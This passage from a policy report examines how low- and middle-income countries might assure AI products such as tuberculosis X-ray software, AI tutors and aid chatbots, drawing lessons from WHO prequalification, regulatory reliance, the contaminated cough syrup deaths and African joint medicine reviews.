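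Organisations that work in the same language may be the most useful group to share a chatbot test. The NGO in the earlier example, which faced $20,000 of local costs, might spend $12,000 of that on questions and markers in the families' language and $8,000 on matters specific to its own programme. If five NGOs that use the language split the $12,000, each would pay about $11,000 in total instead of $20,700. Organisations that use Kiswahili in Kenya and Tanzania could share most of a test, though each country's caseworkers would still have to write the questions about identity papers.

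## Prequalification and reliance: the experience of medicine regulation

Health ministries had to buy products they could not test long before anyone sold them AI. A tablet with half the stated dose of an HIV drug looks the same as a good one, and a patient who gets worse may blame the disease. According to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026), 70 per cent of countries have weak systems for regulating medicines and vaccines, and regulation of diagnostic tests and other devices is even weaker. Many of these countries still buy good medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria because they can use WHO's assessments, which the largest donors require.

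### How a product gets onto WHO's list, and how it comes off

Prequalification began in 1987, when UNICEF was buying vaccines for many countries and needed to know which were safe and effective. WHO added medicines in 2001, at first mainly HIV drugs, and diagnostic tests in 2010. By the end of 2025 it had listed more than 1,700 products.

A company that makes a generic HIV tablet would go through these steps:

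1. The company sends WHO a dossier on the tablet's ingredients, manufacture, shelf life and behaviour in the body. Assessors review it and ask for whatever is missing.
2. Inspectors visit the factory. They may also visit the research firm that ran the studies in the dossier, because a clean factory is no help if someone invented the data.
3. A laboratory may test samples, depending on the type of product.
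4. If the tablet meets the requirements, WHO adds it to a public list and publishes summaries of the assessment and inspection reports. UN agencies and other buyers can then purchase it.
5. WHO goes on inspecting the factory and follows up complaints, failed quality tests and recalls. A product that no longer meets the requirements can lose its place.

Prequalification works similarly for devices. For those used in male circumcision, WHO inspects the factory against ISO 13485, a standard for how device makers manage quality. From 2026, the laboratory evaluation of a diagnostic test's performance is a separate WHO procedure and no longer part of prequalification. Buyers therefore have to find out which checks a product's prequalification covered, and the answer may depend on the year.

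Prequalification is slow. WHO invited makers of molecular tuberculosis tests, which detect the bacterium's genetic material, to apply in the third quarter of 2022. Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra was the first to pass, in December 2024 (WHO 2024). Manufacturers pay WHO fees to apply and to stay on the list, so WHO has a small financial interest in keeping products there. The programme still needs donors, and WHO counts sustained funding among the programme's main difficulties. The programme also needs skilled people. INBIT, a Greek biomedical institute that works with WHO, has circulated a call for outside experts to review device makers' documents remotely.

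WHO credits the programme with enabling billions of dollars' worth of donor-funded purchases each year, lowering prices and raising manufacturing standards. Manufacturers in LMICs now make more than 40 per cent of prequalified medicines and half of prequalified vaccines. These are WHO's own figures, and they show how widely buyers use the list but don't measure how many bad medicines it has kept from patients. Estimating that would require comparing listed and unlisted products bought in the same markets. The rising pass rate among rapid malaria tests, described earlier, is better evidence of the programme's effect on quality.

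### Why manufacturers submit to it

WHO can't ban a medicine or fine the company that makes it. The list has force because large buyers refuse to pay for most products that have not passed this assessment or an equivalent one. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in about 140 countries, sets out its conditions in the Global Fund's *Invitation to Manufacturers* (2026). A medicine must comply with the rules of the country that will use it, and must also have one of the following:

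- WHO prequalification
- approval from a strict regulator, such as the American or European one, or from an authority that WHO has formally listed as reliable
- temporary permission from an independent panel of experts

Unitaid has much the same rules. The Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis products for many countries, opened a 2025 tender only to medicines that met such conditions, according to Stop TB Partnership's *Annex B* (2025). A manufacturer that ignores WHO can still sell to private pharmacies, but it loses some of the largest orders in the world.

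The expert panel addresses the risk that a strict rule may leave patients with no medicine. It reviews products mainly where supplies could run short, for example because fewer than two versions of a medicine have full approval. In most cases the manufacturer must already have applied to WHO or a strict regulator, and its factory must already have passed inspection. Manufacturers therefore cannot use the panel's review to avoid the full assessment permanently.

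Tuberculosis tests show how hard it is to enforce such a rule before enough products have passed. WHO (2021) told manufacturers that UN agencies could keep buying tests it had already recommended only if the tests were prequalified by the end of 2022. No molecular test passed until two years after that date, so enforcing the deadline would have left the agencies with no molecular tests to buy. WHO's *Public announcement to TB in vitro diagnostics manufacturers* (2025) moved the deadline again, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, because several assessments were still unfinished. Donors who wanted to require tested AI products would face the same problem, and would do better to set a deadline only once they know somebody can do the testing.

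### Reliance, recognition and copying

A place on WHO's list doesn't make a medicine legal in any country. The national regulator still has to register the medicine, and can use WHO's work in several ways. Suppose a small country's regulator receives an application for the HIV tablet. If an official approves it only because the tablet is on WHO's list, the regulator has copied a decision. Under recognition, the country has established that another authority's requirements satisfy its own, and it accepts that authority's decisions by law or policy. Under reliance, the regulator gives great weight to WHO's assessment but makes its own decision and is responsible for it. For example, it might accept WHO's findings on the factory and check for itself whether the tablets will keep in the heat of the country's rural clinics.

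Reliance works only if the regulator can see the reasons for the decision it relies on. Under WHO's collaborative registration procedure, the manufacturer agrees that WHO may share its full assessment and inspection reports, not just the public summaries, with national regulators that have promised to keep them confidential. The regulator aims to decide within 90 days. The manufacturer must confirm that the product is the same one WHO assessed, including its ingredients and factory, and the regulator can still refuse it.

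WHO also relies on other regulators. Its assessment of Xpert Ultra drew on a review by Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, according to MLO's *WHO announces first prequalification of a tuberculosis diagnostic test* (2024). A country that relied on WHO would therefore be relying partly on Singapore. This saves a great deal of work, but an error in the first review can reach every country that relies on it. The regulator can limit the risk by finding out who examined the original evidence, since five approvals based on one review amount to one piece of evidence.

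WHO grades national regulators to show which ones others can rely on. A regulator at maturity level 1 has only some elements of a regulatory system. At level 2 it carries out part of the essential work, at level 3 it is stable and functions well, and at level 4 it performs at an advanced level and keeps improving. The 70 per cent of countries with weak systems are roughly those at levels 1 and 2. If that figure refers to WHO's 194 member states, about 136 countries are at levels 1 and 2 and about 58 are at levels 3 and 4.

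A regulator rated highly for medicines may not be able to judge software. Reliance on device regulators is also newer than reliance on medicine regulators. WHO published its first interim list of authorities for medical devices on 14 July 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026). The list can help the health ministry decide whose approval of an AI X-ray reader to trust, but it doesn't help the education office, because an AI mathematics tutor is not a medical device.

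### What the cough syrups got past

In October 2022 WHO warned that four syrups from an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial chemicals that can destroy the kidneys. About 70 children in The Gambia died. These chemicals can get into a syrup if the manufacturer uses a contaminated solvent and doesn't test it first. Children also died in Indonesia from locally made syrups and in Uzbekistan from syrups made by another Indian company. By January 2023 WHO had linked such products to more than 300 deaths in the three countries, mostly of children under five.

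Maiden had a licence to make the four syrups for export only. The Indian government said that the company had not sold them in India and that importing countries usually test what they buy. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test the syrups. Each country could assume that the other had checked them, and the export licence made the assumption look reasonable. India later said that its tests of samples from the same batches found them clean, which conflicts with WHO's tests of bottles from The Gambia.

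From June 2023 India required exporters to have their cough syrup tested by an approved laboratory. The rule did not cover syrup sold within India. In 2025 more than 20 children died in the state of Madhya Pradesh after taking a contaminated syrup that another company had made for the Indian market.

WHO's prequalification programme doesn't cover cough syrups, so it did not fail in these cases. It concentrates on the products that matter most to international buyers and leaves out many everyday medicines. WHO estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in LMICs was substandard or falsified. The estimate pooled many surveys that had not sampled products at random, so the true share could be quite different, but a good list for some medicines can clearly exist alongside a dangerous market for others.

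Like the importers of the syrup, an AI buyer can mistakenly rely on a certificate from the vendor's home country for a product, or a version of it, that nobody there uses. The Global Fund guards against this by refusing to count registration "for export only" as a strict regulator's approval. The health ministry could ask the X-ray vendor whether hospitals in the vendor's home country use the same version for the same purpose. If they don't, the home regulator's approval is much weaker evidence, and the ministry needs evidence from elsewhere. The software may still be good, since a country with little tuberculosis has little need for a tuberculosis reader.

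Familiar names on certificates can also mislead buyers. Indian authorities issue "WHO-GMP" certificates to drug factories they have judged against WHO's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, but WHO doesn't inspect the factories for these certificates. A buyer who sees the name of WHO or an AI standard on a certificate should check who did the assessment.

### Tuberculosis software enters prequalification

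Software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis is the first kind of AI product to enter this system. WHO circulated a draft specification for it in February 2024 (WHO, 2024) and opened a pilot assessment in 2026. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, the software is eligible only if it replaces a human reader and WHO's tuberculosis department has already endorsed it. On 25 September 2026, WHO announced a major expansion of the programme that includes tuberculosis screening technology (WHO, 2026).

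WHO's page on the pilot lists a category of software that may apply for prequalification, but no product that has passed. The six products that met WHO's performance standards in 2025, after testing by FIND, received the endorsement that lets a manufacturer apply. That endorsement does not include the factory-style inspection of how the company works or the checks that continue after listing. A vendor that calls its software "WHO-approved" may mean that it has the endorsement, a pending application or actual prequalification. The ministry can check whether the product and version are on WHO's list of prequalified devices.

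The draft is useful to the ministry even if the final requirements differ, because it shows what an experienced assessor would ask a vendor. Much of the draft concerns product versions. For every version mentioned in the evidence, the manufacturer must list what changed, why, and which tests it ran on that version. If the manufacturer relies on a study of an older version, it must justify the claim that later changes don't affect the result. It must also declare known faults it hasn't fixed and break down its sales by country and version.

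The clinical evidence has to come from X-rays that the developer did not use for training. WHO wants the software compared with at least three radiologists and with laboratory results, on patients from at least two of its six regions. The manufacturer should report results for groups such as older people, people with HIV and people who have had tuberculosis before. It should also say which studies it ran itself and which were independent.

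WHO recommends much larger studies than most buyers could run. If researchers choose X-rays from people whose diagnosis they already know, they should include at least 760 people with tuberculosis and more than 1,500 without it. The South African comparison of 12 products had 258 with the disease and 516 without. If researchers instead recruit people consecutively, without knowing who has the disease, they need more than 3,100 patients in clinics where one in ten has it, or more than 15,350 people in a community where one in 50 does. The community study has to be larger to find the same number of cases, about 310, because the disease is rarer there.

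To address working conditions in LMICs, the draft also says manufacturers should show that the software can recognise a poor image, that non-radiologist staff can use it, and how it performs with and without an internet connection. They should consider at least one field study with such staff in an LMIC. But WHO expects the software to read only digital X-rays in the standard medical format. A ministry whose clinics photograph X-ray film with a phone would be using even a prequalified product outside its assessed use.

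WHO prequalification would show that the software detects tuberculosis safely and about as well as a human reader. WHO deliberately leaves out whether the software improves a screening programme, and the draft makes health ministries and programme managers responsible for studying that. This division is sensible because an outside assessor can't know whether a clinic's patients come back for treatment.

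Purchasing rules for the software are still looser than those for medicines. The Global Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025) includes three software products, CAD4TB, InferRead DR Chest and qXR, without version numbers. It gives "GHTF" as the ground for each product's eligibility. GHTF was an international group of device regulators founded by the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan. The Global Fund adds that the list isn't exhaustive. A ministry can use the list to find products that meet the funder's conditions, but it could still buy a version of a listed product that no tester has examined.

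Regulators are also starting to share information about AI in health more generally. HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, is building a network through which they can exchange information and early warnings about AI health products, and the UK's medicines regulator was among the first to join. A warning system could be more useful for AI than a shared list of approvals, because a ministry could learn about a bad update months before anyone completed a new assessment. The system will depend on clinics reporting faults.

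### Five premises of the medicines model

The argument for copying prequalification depends on features that medicines have and AI products may lack. The table covers the kinds of product in this report, including aid-targeting tools. These tools rank households for cash or food, usually by predicting how poor they are.

| Premise | Tuberculosis X-ray software | AI tutor | Clinical assistant or aid chatbot | Aid-targeting tool |
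|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same after approval | Yes, if the version is locked | Seldom | Seldom | Yes, until someone retrains it |
| Its effect is similar across populations | In part | No | No | No |
| Experts agree on what success is | Yes, for detection | In part | In part | No |
| A few buyers control demand | Largely | No | No | In part |
| Someone can recall a bad product | Yes | Yes, with little effect on past harm | Yes, if the vendor can reach users | Yes, but missed payments remain |

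**The product stays the same.** A manufacturer that wants to change a prequalified tablet's recipe or factory must tell WHO and often wait for its agreement. Software makers change their products far more often, so *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) concludes that X-ray software needs constant evaluation. A ministry can still keep this kind of software unchanged by installing one version on a clinic computer and refusing updates until somebody has tested them.

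WHO's draft refers manufacturers to another solution, an American proposal for plans that set out changes in advance. The manufacturer describes what it intends to alter, how it will test the result and what score the new version must reach. Once the regulator approves the plan, the company doesn't have to apply again for changes within it. This could work well for a company that trains its own X-ray model. The vendor of the NGO's chatbot can't promise as much, because the owner of the underlying model decides when to change or retire it. A simple targeting formula, by contrast, may stay the same for years while the families it describes get richer or poorer.

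**A medicine's effect is similar across populations.** Generic medicines depend heavily on this premise. A company that copies an HIV drug usually tests the tablet on a few dozen healthy volunteers instead of repeating the original trials on thousands of patients. It shows that the copy delivers the same amount of drug to the blood, at about the same rate, as the original. Assessors can then infer that the copy will work as the original did, because a drug's effect once it is in the blood differs little between countries.

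AI has no equivalent of the blood test, so no quick laboratory measurement can show that an AI tutor that helped pupils in Freetown will also help pupils in Lahore. Even for X-ray software, WHO could not combine the accuracy figures from its 2021 review into a single estimate across products or evaluations, so it reported ranges. The software's ability to tell sick people from healthy ones carries over to new places to some extent, but each programme still has to set its own threshold, as Carnimeo and colleagues did in Manila. Some patients also need an adjusted dose of a medicine, but pharmacists don't have to recalculate the dose for each city.

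Assessments of the other products transfer less well between places. A chatbot's answers depend on language and local rules, and a tutor's results depend on lessons and teachers. A targeting tool trained in one region to treat a tin roof as a sign of wealth may overestimate wealth in a region where an aid agency has given everyone tin roofs. A central assessor could check these products' security, privacy and behaviour in dangerous situations, which vary less from place to place, and leave the rest to local tests.

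**Experts agree on what success is.** An assessor can measure whether a tablet contains the right amount of the right drug. A laboratory can establish whether a person has tuberculosis, so assessors can check X-ray software against a firm standard. AI clinical assistants can be judged by several standards, which may conflict. The assistant in Kenya improved clinicians' notes and decisions without clearly improving patients' health, and a regulator would have to choose which of these outcomes to use as the test for passing.

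Education has examinations, but they don't measure everything that a school wants from a tutor, and a pass mark would have to specify how much pupils should improve and over what period. Setting a standard is harder for aid targeting, because people can disagree about who deserves help. If a tool selects the households with the lowest spending but the village thinks that widows should come first, more accurate predictions won't settle the disagreement. An assessor can measure how many of the poorest households the tool misses only after somebody with the authority to define "poorest" has done so.

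**A few buyers control demand.** In this respect, X-ray software resembles medicines quite closely. The Global Drug Facility is selecting suppliers from July to December 2026 and may add the successful ones to its catalogue, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). Candidates must meet the Facility's quality and technical requirements. This selection process, the Global Fund's grants and the prices that CHAI and Unitaid negotiated give a handful of organisations real influence over what vendors test and disclose.

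Nobody has that influence over AI tutors. Schools buy them separately or get them free, and pupils can use a general chatbot on their own phones whatever the ministry decides. Aid chatbots are a small market for vendors and a tiny one for the companies that own the underlying models, so an international list of approved chatbots might attract few applicants. Large funders of aid programmes have more power over targeting tools, because they can require a test as a condition of funding. But many of these tools exist for only one country, so there would be little to compare on a shared list.

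**Someone can recall a bad product.** Every box of medicine has a batch number, so a manufacturer can withdraw the faulty boxes and leave the others on sale. WHO, for example, has published a recall notice for a single batch of 100 mg moxifloxacin tablets, which treat tuberculosis. Cloud software is easier to withdraw, because the vendor can switch it off everywhere within minutes. Withdrawal is harder if clinics run copies offline, or if the vendor contracts with a distributor and doesn't know where the copies are.

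Recalling software also doesn't help the people it has already misclassified. If a clinic has told 500 people that they are healthy based on a faulty version of an X-ray reader, removing that version protects only future patients. Unlike with a medicine, the clinic can run the old X-rays through a corrected version and call back anyone it flags, but only if it has kept the images, the scores, the version number and a way to reach each person. An NGO could correct a chatbot's wrong advice about a cash grant in the same way if it had kept the messages, although it may have deleted them for good privacy reasons. An aid programme can rerun its list of households and pay those it missed, but they will already have gone months without the money.

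A recall also needs somebody to notice the harm. Doctors in The Gambia became suspicious because many small children arrived with failing kidneys within a few months. A missed case of tuberculosis does not stand out in this way. The patient coughs for another six months and perhaps goes to a different clinic, where nobody knows that software read the earlier X-ray as normal.

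## Regional standards and mutual recognition

A health ministry can look up X-ray software on a WHO list, but an education office has no such list for AI tutors, and an NGO has none for aid chatbots. Neighbouring countries could help by agreeing on common requirements and accepting one another's tests. Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America have begun to cooperate on AI, mostly by publishing principles and plans. African medicines regulators have assessed products together for more than a decade, and their record is a better guide to what such cooperation can achieve.

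### Strategy, standard, conformity and enforcement

A vendor may tell the education office that its AI tutor "follows the regional AI framework". How much this means, if anything, depends on what the framework contains.

A strategy sets goals, such as a safe AI tutor in every secondary school by 2030, but contains no requirements that a vendor could fail. A standard turns a goal into requirements, for example that a tutor may make mathematical errors in at most two of every 100 exercises. A conformity procedure specifies how to test whether a tutor meets that limit, including who chooses the exercises, who marks them and which version of the tutor is tested. If a vendor fails the test or never takes it, enforcement might mean that a ministry stops paying or a regulator orders the product off the market.

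Governments often have some parts of an assurance system without the others. England has standards for AI in schools but no body to check products against them, and New York City has only weakly enforced its audit rule for hiring tools.

### What mutual recognition requires

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts products that the other has checked. If a Kenyan laboratory tested an aid chatbot in Kiswahili and it passed, Tanzania would accept the result without repeating the test. Southeast Asian countries signed an agreement of this kind for electrical equipment in 2002. They accept test reports and certificates from laboratories and certifiers on an agreed list, so a kettle maker doesn't need a new safety test for every country.

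Tanzania needs some assurance that the Kenyan laboratory is competent. Accreditation bodies provide it by examining laboratories' staff, methods and records, and they also examine one another. Small countries can share an accreditation body. SADCAS, for example, is based in Botswana and accredits laboratories across much of southern Africa. But accreditation covers only particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to test kettles may have nobody who can judge an AI system's answer about cash grants.

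The two countries' tests must also be comparable, which is harder to achieve for AI than for physical products such as kettles. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, explains that the main standards bodies' vocabularies for risk and evidence only partly overlap, and that laboratories' safety tests are rarely compatible. It describes a new initiative that aims to make a test run in Nairobi carry the same weight in New York.

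Laboratories can check whether their results are comparable by testing the same product. If the Kenyan laboratory gives one frozen version of the chatbot 82 out of 100 and the Tanzanian laboratory gives it 95, they are asking different questions or marking differently. Medical laboratories routinely run such comparisons on identical samples. For chatbots, the laboratories would also have to mark the same set of answers, to separate differences in marking from differences in the questions.

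According to ITU, models now change weekly, so even under a well-run agreement, a yearly certificate soon describes an outdated version of the product. The two countries would have to agree which changes require a new test, and who warns the other when a product starts to fail.

### What the regional AI initiatives contain

In July 2024, the African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030, which encourages member states to write national strategies, train people and manage risks. It does not set a minimum score for AI tutors or chatbots. The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), an intergovernmental body in Nairobi, is better placed to set one because it writes technical standards. Its standards are voluntary until a country adopts them and a buyer or regulator requires them. If ARSO adopted ISO/IEC 42001, for example, vendors would be assessed on their management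 procedures, not on the answers their products give.

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. The guide includes a risk-assessment template, which is more practical than a list of principles, but companies fill it in themselves and there is no pass mark. In October 2025, ASEAN leaders also backed an AI safety network through which governments can share research and build skills.

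Latin American and Caribbean governments signed declarations on AI in Santiago in 2023 and in Montevideo in 2024. UNESCO has supported a policy road map for the Caribbean. Binding rules in the region come from individual countries, such as Peru, which passed an AI law in 2023.

| Initiative | Type | Can a vendor fail it? | Who checks products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union AI strategy | Strategy | No | Nobody |
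| ARSO standards | Standards, voluntary until adopted | Yes, if they set firm requirements | National bodies or hired certifiers |
| ASEAN guides | Voluntary guidance | No, there is no pass mark | The company itself |
| ASEAN AI safety network | Cooperation between governments | No | Nobody, under its founding purpose |
| Santiago and Montevideo declarations | Political commitments | No | Nobody |
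| Caribbean road map | Policy advice | No | Nobody |

Research organisations may produce usable tests sooner than governments. In February 2026 institutes from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. At the launch, its planned first projects included tests in several languages, guidelines for public procurement and an evaluation of AI tools for health workers, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). One speaker, Balaraman Ravindran of the technical university IIT Madras, said several similar networks were starting at once and would need to coordinate. Another, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant, said that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and none of the documents in the table creates such a penalty.

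### Joint medicine reviews in southern Africa

In 2013 the medicine regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to assess applications together. All four had long backlogs and too few assessors. They called the scheme ZaZiBoNa, which combines the first letters of their countries' names and means "look to the future" in Nyanja. All 16 countries in the Southern African Development Community now take part in some way, and nine have the staff and laws to be active members.

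*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme works. A company sends the same application to at least two countries and pays each one's fee. One country's regulator reviews the application and a second checks the review. Assessors from all the active members then discuss the application at a quarterly meeting, and usually need two rounds to make a recommendation. The recommendation has no legal force, so each country still makes its own decision. Countries take turns hosting the meetings and pay for those they host, which has kept the scheme cheap.

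By October 2019 the regulators had finished with 203 products. They recommended 56 per cent and advised against 20 per cent, and companies withdrew the rest. The median time to a recommendation was nine months in most years, which was the target, but 18 months in 2018. These figures leave out the time that countries spent on an application before and after the joint review. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* puts the median at 12 months for the 333 applications assessed by December 2021, and notes that this is much shorter than some members' national procedures. That comparison makes the scheme look faster than it is, because the joint review produces only a recommendation, and a country must still approve the medicine before patients can buy it.

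Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, reviewed 19 documents on such schemes. One evaluation of ZaZiBoNa found that each joint recommendation cost only $2,768, and that 152 of 235 products (64.7 per cent) were registered after joint assessment. Niyibizi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to countries not following through. The scheme also handles only a small part of its members' work. Even in Zimbabwe, a founder and the scheme's coordinator, it accounted for 11 per cent of registrations in 2017 and 2019 and 4 per cent in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*.

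### East Africa's faster reviews and slow approvals

In 2012, the East African Community started its programme to harmonise medicines regulation. *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020) reports that a national review had taken roughly 24 months in Kenya and Tanzania. By 2017, it took 8 to 14 months in Kenya and 10 to 12 in Tanzania. Uganda's review time fell less, from about 18 months to between 14 and 16. The starting figures are estimates made with the help of past applicants, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

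These were reviews by single countries, so joint assessment can't explain the improvement directly. Mashingia and colleagues partly credit a common application format, which the countries adopted in 2015. Companies no longer had to prepare a different file for each country, and regulators could more easily use reviews by WHO or American and European authorities. Between 2015 and 2017, companies sent more than 3,500 applications in the new format directly to national regulators and submitted 49 for joint assessment.

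The median time for a joint review fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, according to Niyibizi and colleagues. The joint review was free, but companies then had to apply to each country separately and pay that country's fee. Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues (2023) measured how long this last step took for products recommended between 2018 and 2021 in *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure*. The target was 116 days, but the medians were 515 days in Tanzania, 582 in Uganda, 649 in Rwanda, 683 in Kenya and 965 in Burundi.

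Other estimates of the delay are lower. The 2020 article gave 60 to 90 days for Tanzania, and Niyibizi and colleagues cite a regional median of seven months against a target of three. Slow payment by companies accounts for some of the delay. But a company would wait 789 days if a joint review took 274 days, the 2020 median, and Tanzania then took 515. That is longer than the two years a national review took before the programme existed. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports that many companies concluded it was quicker to apply to countries separately.

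A joint recommendation also doesn't bring a medicine to every country. The region recommended 69 medicines between 2018 and 2021. Tanzania registered 68 medicines from the joint procedure in that period, but other members registered fewer because companies often didn't apply to them. By 2019 only one jointly assessed product had registrations from five of the region's authorities, and none had more. The best case was the scheme's first two medicines, both for cancer. Tanzania registered them within four months of the application for joint review, and Kenya and Uganda followed, but the manufacturer, Roche, didn't seek registration in the other countries. A regional standard for AI tutors could likewise leave a small country with a list of approved products that no company sells there.

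### Why the countries did not simply recognise one another's decisions

The East African medicines programme originally aimed for full mutual recognition. By 2020 the only such commitment was one-way, with Zanzibar accepting Tanzania's decisions. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Eswatini, Mauritius and Namibia accept South Africa's decisions. None of the three schemes it covers, in eastern, southern and western Africa, had a binding legal framework.

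Differences in capacity are part of the reason. Burundi had three people to review applications, while Tanzania had 55. Burundi trained four pharmacists for joint assessments, but all four left for other jobs. Even experienced regulators sometimes refused to rely on each other, though, and less experienced ones often preferred to build their own skills. As a workable compromise for factories, the regulators agreed to accept a certificate if it came from two of the three strongest authorities (Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda).

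Much of this evidence comes from people who worked for the schemes or their member authorities, which makes the unflattering figures more credible. Donors paid for much of the work, contributing almost $25 million to the East African programme between 2012 and 2017. Members had trouble replacing that money.

### The African Medicines Agency

African governments adopted a treaty in 2019 to create the African Medicines Agency, which began work in October 2025 and inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026 (Radio France Internationale, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, allAfrica, 2026). By then, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty (*African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, allAfrica, 2026). Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, was the 34th (Obinna, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as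 34th AU member state*, 2026).

The agency took seven years to go from a treaty to working committees, even though the countries already had medical regulators, international guidelines and a decade of joint reviews. An AI agency would start with much less. National laws have also changed slowly. The African Union endorsed a model law on medical products in 2016 and wanted at least 25 countries to adopt it by 2020, but fewer than 25 had done so by then, according to *The domestication of the African Union model law on medical products regulation* (2023).

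The agency could still become useful to a health ministry that buys AI. One of its seven committees covers medical devices and new diagnostic technologies, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Production de médicaments*, and software that reads X-rays would fall under that committee. The agency's head, Delese Mimi Darko, writes in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that it aims to end wholly separate processes in every country without replacing national authorities. An AI tutor is outside the agency's field, so the education office would need a different body.

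### The case for acting as a region

Countries that ask for the same test give vendors a reason to take it. Suppose testing an AI tutor costs its vendor $40,000, and a contract with one country earns the vendor $15,000. If only one country demands the test, the vendor will leave. If five countries demand the same test, the vendor can earn $75,000 by passing it once. If they demand five different tests, the cost rises to $200,000 and the vendor will leave. Even a modest regional standard could help small countries secure a test that none of them could secure alone. They could use the same bargaining power to make vendors announce updates in advance.

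Languages that cross borders are another reason for regional cooperation. At the launch of the Global South network, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that the local expression for "waters have broken", a sign that a woman is in labour, translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes the words literally could miss an emergency. People speak Chichewa, also called Nyanja, in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique, so one set of medical phrases in that language could serve all three countries. Sets in Kiswahili and Spanish could be shared more widely, across East Africa and Latin America.

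However, regional borders seldom match language borders. West Africa's medicine scheme had to work in English, French and Portuguese, which Sithole and colleagues report complicated and delayed the scheme. Most West Africans also speak other languages at home, and no regional body is likely to cover those soon. Masakhane, a research network, works on about 50 of the more than 2,000 documented African languages.

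The medicine schemes also suggest that companies will avoid a strict regional test if they can. Some East African regulators had been waiving the requirement to show that a generic medicine delivers the same amount of drug as the original. The joint reviewers insisted on it, but companies could still apply to national regulators instead. A vendor with a weak chatbot would also avoid the regional test unless buyers refused untested products.

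The most serious objection to joint review of AI is that it is too slow. If the joint review took 259 days and the national step seven months, a decision would take more than 15 months. The Gemini model in the Sierra Leonean tutor trial changed within a few weeks. A region that tried to approve each version would be reviewing versions that had already been replaced.

East Africa's common application format is therefore a better model for AI than its joint approvals. Countries could agree on one file that every vendor must complete, listing the product's version, the underlying model, the languages tested, the test questions and the results. They could also agree on how laboratories should run and mark certain tests, and let each ministry or NGO make its own decision about the product. This doesn't require a treaty or a new agency. A ministry could start using the file in its next tender,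 even if its neighbours were still negotiating.

### National policies without institutions

A regional standard depends on someone in each country to apply it. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former civil servants from Bangladesh, compare several countries' AI policies with the institutions those countries have. Their article covers selected cases and is not a survey, but the gaps they describe are specific.

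Rwanda approved its national AI policy in April 2023 and estimated that it would cost $76.5 million over five years. As of 2023 the country had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 per cent of that, though it may have raised more since. By April 2026, the Responsible AI Office that the policy promised had still not opened. Rwanda has made progress on more basic needs. The share of people using the internet, for example, rose from 26 per cent in 2020 to 62 per cent in 2024.

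Indonesia launched its AI strategy in 2020, with plans for five sectors up to 2045. The strategy called for an AI ethics council, which still did not exist in April 2026. By then the police and other agencies had begun to use facial recognition without a legal framework. The national data centre also suffered a major breach in 2024. Ghana's cabinet took more than two years to approve a strategy launched in October 2023, and the office that the strategy promised had not been set up either. Bangladesh's policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. Chowdhury and Das expect one of them, the data authority, to start with about a dozen officials borrowed from a ministry, most of whom have no background in machine learning.

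An unenforced policy can leave a buyer worse off than no policy, because the education office might assume somebody has checked the tutor. India and The Gambia could each assume the other had tested the cough syrups in the same way. Before relying on a national or regional rule, the office should ask which body applies it and ask for an example of a product that failed that body's checks.

Outsiders often help to write AI policies, and some have an interest in the result. Google committed $2.1 million to the development of Nigeria's AI strategy, according to Chowdhury and Das, and a Google report that guided the strategy recommended cloud services of the kind Google sells. Chowdhury and Das recommend that governments start with a single well-funded regulator and two or three sectors, and train civil servants before introducing AI. A country that did this only for health would be more useful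 to a neighbour seeking mutual recognition than a country with a complete AI law but no staff to enforce it.

### Adopting ISO or European rules instead

A country or region could adopt requirements from ISO or the European Union instead of drafting its own, which would save substantial work for a ministry with few lawyers and no engineers. Large vendors already prepare documents for both, and small vendors would have to learn one set of rules instead of several. Common terms would also make test results easier to compare.

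*Transparency for Trust* (Oliveira, Veiga and colleagues, 2025) argues that imported rules often fit poorly with poorer countries' laws, languages and technical capacity. The brief offers more proposals than evidence, but the EU AI Act shows how the problem could arise. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI tutor that assesses pupils to steer their learning can count as high-risk. Its vendor must then meet requirements on data, accuracy, records and human oversight. For most high-risk uses outside medicine and biometrics, however, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself. An education office that required "EU conformity" could therefore receive only the vendor's own declaration.

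The NGO would gain even less. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about identity papers must tell people they are talking to a machine, but the Act generally doesn't require its answers to be accurate. A tool that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits does count as high-risk, which would help with aid targeting if the rule were enforced.

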